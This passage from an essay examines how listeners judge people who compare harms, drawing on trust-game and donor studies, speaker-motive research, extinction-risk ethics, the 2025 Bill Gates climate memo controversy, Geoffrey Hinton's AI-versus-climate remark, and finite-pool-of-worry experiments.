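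*Scientific American* reported that people trusted the pushers more when they called the decision difficult, which overstates these results. It also quotes David Pizarro, one of the researchers, who says people want a leader to "genuinely have or at least be really good at displaying" the right emotions. Reluctant pushers didn't receive more money, perhaps because people can display emotions they don't have. Anyone can say a decision was hard, and saying so doesn't change what they decided. A speaker who expresses regret before ranking two death tolls may seem less callous, but I don't expect listeners to rely on that speaker much more.

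### When the listener agrees

Accepting a sacrifice does not always make a person less trusted. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) wrote 32 versions of one dilemma. Gas is leaking into a hospital room of patients, and a doctor must decide whether to clear it through the ventilation system, which would send it into a room with one soldier. The versions differed in whether the gas was lethal, whether it threatened three patients or ten, and whether the doctor had caused the leak, among other things. After exclusions, 930 Americans each played eight trust games with partners whose answers to the dilemma they had seen, and said what they would do themselves.

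Participants' own answers affected how much they trusted a partner far more than any detail of the dilemma did. Those who would have vented the gas gave about 2.7 more credits out of 10 to a partner who agreed with them than to one who refused. Those who would have refused gave about 1.5 fewer credits to a partner who would have vented it than to one who also refused. Since most participants favoured venting the gas, participants overall placed more trust in partners who accepted the sacrifice.

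Bostyn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found a general penalty because they mostly used dilemmas in which the majority rejects the killing. This would also explain the soldier's case, where three quarters of participants favoured the killing. It fits the footbridge results less well, because participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves didn't consistently prefer others who would, although they did in a pilot study for the gas experiment.

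In the first study in Myers and Everett (2025), *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 1,008 people in Britain read advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding everyone hiding in a cellar. Agreement with the advice strongly predicted trust in the adviser. But even after the researchers controlled for agreement, people trusted advisers who rejected the killing somewhat more than advisers who endorsed it.

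Their second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which nobody gets killed. In one, a man has to choose between a charity that prevents malaria abroad and a guide dog for a child at his son's school. People trusted the adviser who recommended the malaria charity less, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether people agreed with the advice. People seem to have trusted that adviser less because they disagreed with the recommendation, not because the adviser was thinking about the greater good.

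This may help explain why speakers misjudge how a comparison will sound. Someone who ranks dangers in front of colleagues who already accept the ranking may seem sensible and even gain their trust. The same person can then repeat the comparison to the public and be surprised by the reaction.

### Donors who do the sums

The dilemmas are about killing, but people also judge how others decide whom to help. In *Does maximizing good make people look bad?*, Montealegre, Bush and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of donor across seven studies. "Deliberators" chose a charity by weighing how much good it would do for the money, while "empathizers" responded to the feelings of the people it helps. Participants thought deliberators were less moral and less desirable as social partners. People also accurately predicted that deliberators would be judged more harshly. When the researchers drew attention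 to reputation, participants became more likely to give to causes that evoked more empathy but did less good for the money.

One experiment included donors who weighed cost-effectiveness and also expressed empathy for the recipients. Participants rated these donors' morality close to that of donors who only empathised, and their reasonableness closer to that of donors who only weighed cost-effectiveness. So calculation may do little damage to a donor's reputation, as long as the donor also shows some empathy.

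This looks more promising for a speaker than the results on reluctance do. Empathy is closer to what an offended listener thinks is missing, because it is about the victims, whereas "this was a hard decision" is about the speaker. But the donors were giving money away, which already counts in their favour. Samuel G. B. Johnson, in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, found that people praise a generous act mainly for what the giver gave up, not for how much good it did. Someone who only compares two death tolls hasn't given up anything, so a sentence of sympathy from them may count for less.

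### Whether the inference is accurate

People can be confident but wrong about someone's character. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports experiments in which some participants played the other side of the trust game and decided how much money to return. People expected those who rejected the trapdoor killing to be more trustworthy, but they were no more trustworthy than those who accepted it.

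Weighing costs and benefits doesn't mean someone is cold either. In a study summarised in Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'*, researchers looked at people who had given a kidney to a stranger and at effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to help others most. Empathy and reasoning each predicted more generous help, and they worked well together. These people are unusual, but they show that someone can weigh costs and benefits and still care.

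People can also distrust calculation because of how they expect it to affect society. *Self-Defeating Utilitarianism* reports six studies with 2,626 people. Participants generally expected a society that tried to maximise welfare to defeat its own purpose. A listener with that view might think a speaker is kind and still not want them in charge of the budget.

People also want different things from different roles. It's reasonable to want a health minister, but not a sister, to give strangers the same weight as family. According to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people associate rejecting a sacrifice with warmth and accepting one with competence. Myers and Everett describe earlier research in which people who put the general good above their own friends and family seemed worse as friends but better as political leaders.

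### From dilemmas to risk comparisons

None of these experiments tested a risk comparison. Someone who says that mass shootings kill fewer people than car accidents isn't proposing to kill or use anybody. If people judge someone who would push the man off the footbridge harshly mostly because he would be using the man, they should judge someone who only compares risks much less harshly, as they did the person who switched the trolley. The malaria charity case suggests the same.

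A comparison more closely resembles the footbridge dilemma when it supports a policy that would leave some people exposed to harm. In late 2020, Everett, Colombatto and Crockett led a study in which 23,929 people in 22 countries read about leaders' positions on pandemic dilemmas. These included whether to consider reopening schools and the economy or stay in lockdown, whether to give young patients priority for scarce ventilators, and whether to require everyone to carry a tracing device. Leaders lost trust when they accepted harm to some people for the greater good, but gained it when they wanted to send medicine or protective equipment wherever in the world people needed it most instead of keeping it for their own citizens.

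The researchers measured trust partly by having participants vote for a leader to control a group's donation to charity. Participants knew that the leader could keep some of the money. The loss of trust affected how they voted as well as what they said about the leaders.

The researchers connect this with the outrage in the United States when President Trump argued that "we cannot let the cure be worse than the problem itself". He was comparing risks, and he had the power to act on the comparison. But many people thought he was wrong about the facts, or suspected he was more worried about the economy than about either group of victims, so the outrage doesn't show that they objected to weighing harms as such.

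The donor studies probably apply best to comparisons of risks, because choosing between charities resembles choosing between dangers. But participants in most of these experiments knew almost nothing about the person they were judging except one answer. In public life, listeners often know who employs the speaker and what the speaker has said before, and that can easily matter more.

### The same words from different people

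Myers and Everett showed how much the speaker alone can matter. They told some participants that moral advice came from a human expert and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the same advice less when they thought it came from an AI, and those who agreed with its advice were less confident that they would agree with the AI next time.

The speaker's interests can change how a comparison sounds too. Suppose it's true that more children drown in garden ponds than die from swallowing button batteries, and four people say so in public:

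- **A company that makes the batteries.** It gains if parents worry less, and it is responsible for the smaller harm. Parents may hear an excuse.
- **A safety regulator.** It has to divide its inspectors between hazards, so parents can see why it would compare them. If it has been slow to act on batteries, though, they may think it is defending its record.
- **A parent whose child died from swallowing a battery.** Nobody is likely to think this parent considers such deaths unimportant. The parent may simply want to save other children. But another bereaved parent could still resent it, since losing one child doesn't give anyone the right to speak for every family.
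- **A campaigner for pond fences.** The campaigner clearly cares about dead children, but also competes with the battery campaign for money and attention. Battery campaigners may feel that their cause is being used to advertise another one.

All four statements are equally true. What differs is what each speaker stands to gain, and what they are likely to want next.

Research on persuasion suggests that listeners adjust for a speaker's self-interest. In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an experiment in which students read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts but very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, which went against his own interests. By the same logic, parents would take a battery maker very seriously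 if it announced that its product was more dangerous than they had thought.

A company may also make matters worse just by arguing from numbers. Everett and colleagues cite research showing that people who argue from consequences seem more self-interested than people who argue from principles. But listeners don't always become suspicious. The mock jurors became more lenient after hearing from the asbestos company's own expert.

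### Criticism from outside

Outsiders can meet resistance even when they have nothing to gain. Matthew Hornsey and other psychologists found that people take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. They called this the intergroup sensitivity effect. For example, Australians reacted more defensively to criticism of Australians from a foreigner than to the same criticism from another Australian.

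Hornsey and Armin Imani later tested whether outsiders could overcome this by knowing the group well. Australians responded no better to criticism from foreigners who had lived in Australia than from those who hadn't. Their response depended more on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive, and they were more likely to think so of fellow Australians.

A risk comparison isn't normally a criticism of a group, but it becomes one if listeners hear "you're overreacting". A scientist who offers flood victims such a comparison is an outsider to their loss, and listing qualifications probably won't help much. Having helped flood victims before might help more, since it is better evidence of good intentions. Being an insider is an advantage here, but it doesn't make a speaker any more accurate, since a flood victim may know very little about the probability of human extinction.

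### When a motive is evidence

"You would say that" can be a good reply or an evasion. One way to tell which is to ask how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a factory's emissions are safe. The company would call them safe 95% of the time if they were, and 90% of the time if they weren't. An independent inspector would also call safe emissions safe 95% of the time, but would say the same of dangerous ones only 10% of the time. After hearing each of them say "safe", you should believe it with these probabilities:

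company: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

inspector: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

A company's assurance that a risk is small is almost no evidence about the risk, so it should leave a listener's estimate roughly unchanged. Suspicious listeners often take the assurance as a sign that the risk is large. That would make sense only if the company were more likely to reassure people when it had something to hide, for instance if it never mentioned safety until someone fell ill.

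A speaker's motive is also a good reason to check what they have left out. A company that could make several true comparisons will probably choose the most flattering, like the mine owner who cites deaths per ton of coal instead of deaths per miner. Listeners can ask for the others. The same applies to an AI executive who says that the harms of today's systems are small, and to a campaigner who needs donations.

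Motives matter most when the speaker is asking for power or freedom from oversight. A battery maker might say that ponds are more dangerous than batteries, so it should be allowed to set its own safety standards. Parents would then have to predict how the company will behave, and its interests are some of the best evidence they have.

But once anyone can check the figures, the speaker's motive has little bearing on whether they are right. If a company compares battery deaths with drownings and both numbers come from coroners, replying "you would say that" doesn't show that either number is wrong. A parent would do better to answer that the company could secure the battery compartment with a screw, which would be a good idea regardless of how many children drown in ponds.

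## Climate change measured against human extinction

Coroners' records can be used to estimate a child's risk of drowning in a pond, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk of another. Someone who says that climate change is far less likely than an engineered pandemic to wipe out humanity is also using an unusual measure, since most disasters people worry about have almost no chance of killing everyone.

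### Two invented risks

Suppose risk A is almost certain to kill 40 million people. Risk B has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and otherwise harms nobody.

A has five times as many expected deaths as B. But A can't wipe out humanity and B might, so B comes first if you compare the chance of extinction. B can also come first if you count the people who would otherwise have been born. If another 100 billion people would have lived after us, the expected loss from B is 0.001 × 108 billion, or 108 million lives.

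| Measure | Risk A | Risk B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely number of deaths | 40 million | 0 | A |
| Expected deaths | 40 million | 8 million | A |
| Chance of extinction | 0 | 0.1% | B |
| Expected lives lost, counting 100 billion future people | 40 million | 108 million | B |

In the last row, B overtakes A once extinction would prevent more than 32 billion future lives, because 0.001 × (8 billion + 32 billion) is 40 million. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would only have to last about another 250 years for that many people to be born.

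People can therefore agree on every fact about A and B and still disagree about which is worse. Real dangers are also less clear-cut than these two. Climate change is mostly like A, because it is already killing people and will kill many more without ending humanity, but it may also carry a small chance of something much worse.

### Why extinction might count for so much

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the second difference was greater.

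Killing 99% of today's population would mean 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add 80 million more. But 80 million survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the last 1% of deaths might prevent nearly all of human history. This argument can also persuade people who value more than total happiness, because extinction would end science, art and any chance of people treating each other better.

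The philosopher Nick Bostrom made extinction part of a broader category, existential risk, in a 2002 paper. He wrote that people learned to handle danger through repeated disasters, such as Chernobyl, both world wars and AIDS. These were tragic for the people affected, he said, but from the perspective of humankind even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he calculated that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives.

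In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours. These are one careful person's judgments, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his estimate was three times too high for pandemics and three times too low for climate change, pandemics would still be nearly four times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

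There is a good case for giving extinction special weight. After any other disaster, survivors can learn and prepare for the next one. Counting future people also extends a principle many people already accept, that a stranger's life is worth as much as a neighbour's. It would be odd if someone born in 2300 mattered less just because of the date.

AI can still rank above climate change if we count only people alive today. If half of Ord's 1 in 10 chance consists of outcomes in which everyone dies, the expected toll among them is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million. Two million climate deaths every year for a century would come to 200 million. But if the chance that AI kills everyone is only 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000, far below that of climate change unless we also count future generations. Much of the disagreement about AI and climate change is therefore about how likely extinction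 is. Whether to count future generations matters most to people who think the chance is small.

### "Mere ripples"

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk and is now one of the field's fiercest critics, finds Bostrom's remark callous. The events Bostrom calls ripples include the Holocaust and tens of millions of other deaths in the Second World War, and Torres thinks something is wrong with a view on which these deaths barely matter.

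Defenders can fairly reply that Bostrom called these events tragic in the same sentence, and that he was asking whether they had changed humanity's long-term fate. But he could have made the same argument by writing that even the Second World War didn't decide the fate of our species. "Mere" also implies that the events matter little, and someone whose family was murdered in one of them has good reason to object.

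Torres also worries that if a minuscule cut in existential risk is worth 100 million lives, it could seem to justify terrible acts, or at least the neglect of people who are poor now. Most defenders answer that there are limits on what you may do to people, however large the benefit. This answer handles atrocities better than neglect, because a donor who moves all their money from malaria nets to research on extinction hasn't violated anybody's rights. To explain what is wrong with that (if anything is), defenders have to say that people who are suffering now have a claim on us that the expected number of lives saved can't simply outweigh.

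Other philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything. If they are right, B's figure in the last row of the table falls back to 8 million, below A's. The usual reply is that most of us would think it terrible if ours were the last generation, even if nobody died early. That's a reason to care about the future, but it doesn't establish how many present deaths the future is worth.

The chance of extinction is the hardest measure to defend on its own, because it doesn't count preventing 40 million deaths as a benefit. Parfit never suggested that a war killing 99% of people would be a small matter, but a sentence like "this won't wipe out humanity" refers only to extinction.

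### What Bill Gates argued

Bill Gates used such a sentence on 28 October 2025, two weeks before COP30, the United Nations climate summit in Brazil. Gates (2025), in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo addressed to the summit, rejected a "doomsday view" and wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, particularly in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". The same is true of malaria and malnutrition, the problems he wanted people to take more seriously. His actual argument used a different measure:

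1. Aid to poor countries never exceeded 1% of rich countries' budgets, and it is shrinking. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less money over the next five years than over the last five.
2. Diseases and other health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million people a year. Heat kills about 500,000, and natural disasters directly kill 40,000 to 50,000.
3. Some health programmes save lives very cheaply. Gavi has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, which works out at a little over $1,000 each.
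4. Healthier and richer people cope better with bad weather. When researchers at the University of Chicago allowed for expected economic growth in poor countries, the projected number of climate deaths fell by more than half.
5. So money meant for the poorest people should go wherever it improves their lives most, even if other projects would cut emissions more.

Extinction does not appear in any of these steps. Gates also wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented is "hugely beneficial" and said he was putting more of his own money into making clean technology as cheap as fossil fuels.

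The argument has some weak spots. Gates wanted the world to deal with problems "in proportion to the suffering they cause", which repeats Cohen and Lee's mistake, though elsewhere in the memo he used a better test, the cost of saving a life. The Gavi figure is also an average over 25 years, and the next child may cost more to reach than the last.

### Which budget the money comes from

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather agreed with much of this. In The Climate Brink's *On the Gates climate memo*, he called the cuts to American aid a humanitarian catastrophe and said that rich countries' spending in the poorest ones should go mainly to development and to preparing for a warmer climate. But that spending is a small part of what the world spends on climate change. The world spent over $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, mostly in rich and middle-income countries that were building their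 own power supplies or buying electric cars. Hausfather saw little reason to think that if the United States cut its solar subsidies, the savings would go to vaccines in Africa.

This is the best objection to the memo. Gates was right that a fixed aid budget forces choices, but his complaint that the doomsday outlook is "diverting resources" is much less convincing for money that was never going to be aid. Whether worry is limited like an aid budget is a separate question. He again blurred the difference between aid and other money in a television interview. Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* quotes him asking whether it would be smart to stop funding all vaccines to save 0.1 degree of warming, a choice that is hard to imagine any government facing.

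Some critics thought Gates was too rich to argue that money is short. Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at Brown University, said it was "quite rich for a billionaire to say we don't have enough money". This argument is weak because Gates has a little over $100 billion, and the world spends up to twenty times that on clean energy every year. Kevin Book, an energy analyst, told Axios that scarcity applies to billionaires and governments alike.

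In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), a discussion among four climate scientists, Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist at the Nature Conservancy, objected that Gates treated climate change as a separate problem, the last in a long row of buckets after poverty, hunger and disease. She called it "the hole in every other bucket", because it makes all of those problems worse. The climatologist Mann (2025) similarly asked in *Nature* how anyone could get rid of malaria in a rapidly warming world.

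Hayhoe's metaphor exposes a difficulty in step 2. Gates himself noted that people caught in floods are now more likely to die from a waterborne disease than from drowning. If a malnourished child catches cholera after a flood and dies, the death could be attributed to climate, disease or poverty. The gap between 8 million and 500,000 depends partly on how such deaths are classified.

But she went too far when she said that nobody can fill the bucket without patching the hole. On Gates's figures, Gavi's vaccines have prevented 19 million deaths since 2000, even as the planet warmed. Clean water would save the child whether or not warming had made the flood worse. The links between the problems are a reason to give climate change more weight, but they don't show that the next million dollars of aid would do more good if spent on cutting emissions.

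### What the threshold leaves out

Most of these objections concern the five steps. Critics made separate complaints about the sentence on humanity's demise, and they conflated several of them.

One criticism of the memo was that measuring climate change against extinction overlooks its victims. Daniel Swain, who studies extreme weather, said the memo opened with a "false binary" that suggests anything short of the end of humanity is manageable. Hausfather quoted a colleague, Kate Marvel, as saying that we can do a lot better than "not extinct". *Climate Gates*, a reply by the veteran climate campaigner McKibben, called the end of civilisation "the lowest of low bars".

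This complaint gained much of its force from Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on the day Gates published. McKibben cited early insurance estimates of damage worth between 30% and 250% of the country's annual income. Cobb called it "just gutting" to hear someone frame the issue as extinction or nothing while this was happening. Mann (2025), in *You can’t reboot the planet if you crash it*, said that Gates had redefined bad timing. Gates was writing for the summit, but his readers saw his words beside pictures of the storm, and the timing hurt him much as it had hurt Tyson.

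The complaint fits the sentence better than it fits the memo as a whole. Gates mentioned people in the poorest countries in that sentence, and spent most of the memo on how to help them. He was weighing poor people who might die of malaria against poor people who might die in floods, which is a tragic trade-off in Tetlock's sense. But parts of the memo do pass quickly over people who will suffer. Gates wrote that people will be able to "live and thrive in most places on Earth", and only later that most people near the equator won't be able to move. He also wrote that some outdoor work will have to pause in the hottest hours. Swain found this badly out of touch with how people in poor places live, and it's easy to see why, since by Gates's own account a typical small farmer makes about $2 a day.

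Swain had been inclined to sympathise with the memo until he heard Gates respond to its critics in interviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Gates doesn’t regret his controversial climate memo* (2025), Gates asked "What world do they live in?" and called the problem "a numeric game in a world with very finite resources". The second remark restates his argument, but "game" is an unfortunate word for deciding who gets help. The remarks also gave readers more evidence for judging whether the opening was careless or dismissive.

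### Whether anyone had predicted extinction

Another complaint was that Gates had refuted something nobody believes. Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper suggesting that climate change would drive humans extinct in this century or the next couple. She accepted that Gates was right, but called his argument a straw man because he spoke as if scientists were saying otherwise.

The memo doesn't say who holds the doomsday view, and later says only that the view misleads much of "the climate community". That vagueness was a mistake. Denying a claim usually suggests that someone has made it, so readers had to guess who, and climate scientists could reasonably think the memo meant them.

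Some people do hold something like the view Gates was correcting, even if few of them are climate scientists. MasterResource, a free-market blog hostile to most climate policy, quotes Joe Romm, a colleague of Mann's at the University of Pennsylvania, as replying that warming "could well 'decimate civilization'". Mann has long criticised doomism, and in *Nature* he gave the example of a writer who had announced that "it may be too late". When Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for a 2021 paper, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed".

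Much of the disagreement is about wording. In *Bill Gates Shakes Up the Climate Discussion*, Pielke quotes Mann responding to the memo by calling climate change "an existential threat", and treats this as the sort of claim Gates was answering. But Mann went on to talk about security, food and water, so he probably didn't mean extinction. For a low-lying island state, the phrase can be literally true, because the country may cease to exist. Gates was imprecise too. He denied that climate change would be "the end of civilization" and that it would lead to "humanity's demise", as if these were the same thing, but civilisation could collapse with billions of survivors. Hausfather thought the extinction line was a bit of a straw man, but also that some people should be more careful with the phrase "existential threat".

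Several specialists thought Gates was right and that his point needed making. Hulme (2025), a geographer who had published a book against climate alarmism two years earlier, wrote "I fully agree" in *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'* and described climate change as a real risk but not an existential one. Pielke, a political scientist, welcomed the memo as climate realism but thought Gates was wrong about why forecasts of warming had fallen. He thought the extreme forecasts had always assumed far too much coal. Abramson (2025), the dean of Columbia University's climate school, defended the change of emphasis in *Fortune*, which disclosed that Gates is a major donor to the school. McKibben had complained that few organisations could afford to answer Gates because so many depend on his money. The donation is a reason to check Abramson's argument but not to reject it, and Hulme and Pielke had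 held similar views for years.

### A sentence that opponents can quote

The remaining complaint came from Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, who said that Gates's words were "bound to be misused" by people who want to destroy efforts to deal with climate change. His complaint doesn't depend on whether Gates was right.

AFP's *Trump declares victory against climate 'hoax' after Bill Gates comments* (2025) quotes Trump's post from the day after Gates's memo: "I (WE!) just won the War on the Climate Change Hoax." Trump added that Gates had finally admitted to being completely wrong. Corporate Knights' *Survey* reports that a Fox News panel concluded from the memo that people need cheap and abundant fossil fuels. Gates called Trump's version a "gigantic misreading", and he was right, since the memo says that climate change is a very important problem that needs to be solved.

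Hayhoe said the memo's substance was fine, but most people see only the surface message and conclude that we have to choose and that climate change isn't so important. Gates had partly anticipated this. He wrote that some advocates would take the memo for "a sneaky way of arguing that we shouldn't take climate change seriously", and added a paragraph to rule that out. The paragraph did little to correct people who never read that far, and it didn't sway those who wanted the memo to play down climate change.

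McKibben thought Gates shouldn't have published the memo at all, because the president's reaction was so predictable. That standard is too strict, because opponents can misuse almost any honest statement about a risk, including frightening ones. Mann argues in *Nature* that states that depend on oil revenue use doomism to make climate action look hopeless. If both "it won't end humanity" and "it may be too late" help the same people, scientists who had to avoid helping them could say very little. It's also unclear how much the memo changed. Trump already called climate change a hoax, and nobody has shown that a government altered its policy because of the memo.

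The complaint applies more strongly to the opening line, because Gates could have made the same case for vaccines without it. By January 2026, when Trump was pulling the United States out of major climate organisations, Gates had shifted his emphasis towards government policy. Bloomberg's *Gates Warns ‘Market Forces’ Not Enough to Address Climate Change* (2026) quotes his annual letter as saying that government policies in rich countries are "still critical".

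### Geoffrey Hinton's hedge

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In an interview with Reuters, he compared those dangers with climate change. "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change," he said, and he called it a huge risk too. "But I think this might end up being more urgent." He added that it's easy to recommend what to do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon.

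Hinton said that AI "might" be a "more urgent" danger than climate change, which doesn't necessarily mean a bigger one. A danger can be more urgent because it will arrive sooner or because nobody yet knows how to deal with it, and his remark about carbon suggests he was thinking at least partly of the second reason.

Much of this got lost as others repeated it. The *South China Morning Post* kept the "may" in its headline. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton accurately but introduced the quotation with the claim that "even the threat of climate change doesn't compare to A.I." HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* also dropped the hedge in a headline. Three years later, the Chinese essay *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026) still said that Hinton considers AI even "more urgent" than climate change, omitting both the "might" and his remark about not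 devaluing climate change.

Hinton's remark caused far less controversy than Gates's memo. The disclaimer may have helped, but the two cases differ in so many other ways that it's hard to attribute much of the difference to it. Hinton was warning about AI and mentioned climate change to show how serious he thought the risk was. He didn't ask anyone to move money, and he had none of Gates's influence over climate budgets. His remark also didn't coincide with a hurricane making landfall, as Gates's memo did. Another comparison Hinton made that month, which ranked his own concerns above those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, was badly received.

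Gates now talks about AI in similar terms. In *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Fried (2026) quotes him as saying that on the current course there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He worries about lost jobs, injustice and systems that people can't control. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates urged members of the incoming US Congress to make AI their top priority. Taken literally, that puts AI above climate change and malaria. But a call to put one danger first doesn't single out any other danger as smaller, so flood victims have much less reason to hear it as a remark about them.

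## Whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another

A call to put AI first could harm flood victims even if nobody mentions floods. If members of Congress can deal with only so many problems in a session, working on AI leaves them less time for flood defences. Comparing the two dangers makes this threat to flood victims more obvious, because listeners can tell which danger might have to wait. A campaigner for flood victims could accept every figure in the comparison and still not want it to spread.

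This fear assumes that two causes share a fixed total, so one can gain only if the other loses. That was roughly true of the aid budgets Bill Gates wrote about, but it may not be true of worry, news coverage or legislators' time.

A cause can also get more attention while its share of attention falls. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, all on present harms. After some scientists warn about extinction, readers get interested and the paper starts running twenty a month, five of them on extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 75%, but the number of stories about them has risen from ten to fifteen. A campaigner who complains about the share and the scientists who cite the number could both be telling the truth. Neither figure shows how many stories about present harms the paper would have run without the scientists' warning.

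### The finite pool of worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested that people have limited emotional resources for coping with events, and so prefer to spread bad ones out over time. The psychologist Elke Weber applied this idea to risk. Under her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who worry more about one danger worry less about others because their capacity for worry is limited. If that's right, a speaker who frightens people about extinction could make them less worried about biased hiring software, even without comparing the two.

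In an early test, Argentine farmers worked through the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews later studies with similar findings, including some in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during economic crises. The studies of economic crises are harder to interpret because a recession changes many things besides what people worry about.

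### What happened when Covid arrived

The pandemic gave researchers a much better test, because it was sudden, frightening and unrelated to whether the climate was warming. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares what 1,858 people in Britain said about climate change in April 2019 with their answers to the same questions in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

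On three of the four questions about how serious climate change was, the answers hadn't clearly changed. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

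What people talked about changed much more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020. Some of that fall may be because people tweeted more about everything else, but they don't seem to have decided that climate change mattered less.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there was limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who had proposed the finite pool of worry, was one of them. A poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite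 Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that attention to terrorism also fell while worry about it did not. The terrorism result helps because some people see Covid and climate change as related, so worry about Covid might have sustained their worry about climate change.

Other evidence fits Weber's original idea better. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions became less common when Covid surged, especially in 2020. But the most anxious people may have stopped tweeting about the climate, which would produce the same drop even if nobody felt calmer. The British survey avoids this problem by following the same people, but it asked mostly about their beliefs rather than their feelings, and people can worry less about climate change while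 still believing it is serious.

Ukrainians hit hardest by the war were more worried about the climate. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Those who said the war had completely changed their lives had 2.4 times the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with those it had affected relatively little. However, the survey was done at only one point in time, and people who worry a lot in general might give high answers to both questions.

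Support for action may be more fragile than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans supported climate policies less if the message they read also mentioned Covid or Russian military aggression. A different experiment found that the war in Ukraine had not made Germans less willing to support climate action. The evidence is mixed, but the first result should alarm campaigners more than any fall in worry, because people who are still worried about a problem may want the government to deal with something else.

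### Headlines about the end of humanity

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about what AI is doing now. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

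One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

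| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (clear) | not asked | +0.25 (clear) |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (clear) | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
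| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Clear" means statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

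The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't lower people's ratings of how capable it was of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they raised them. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

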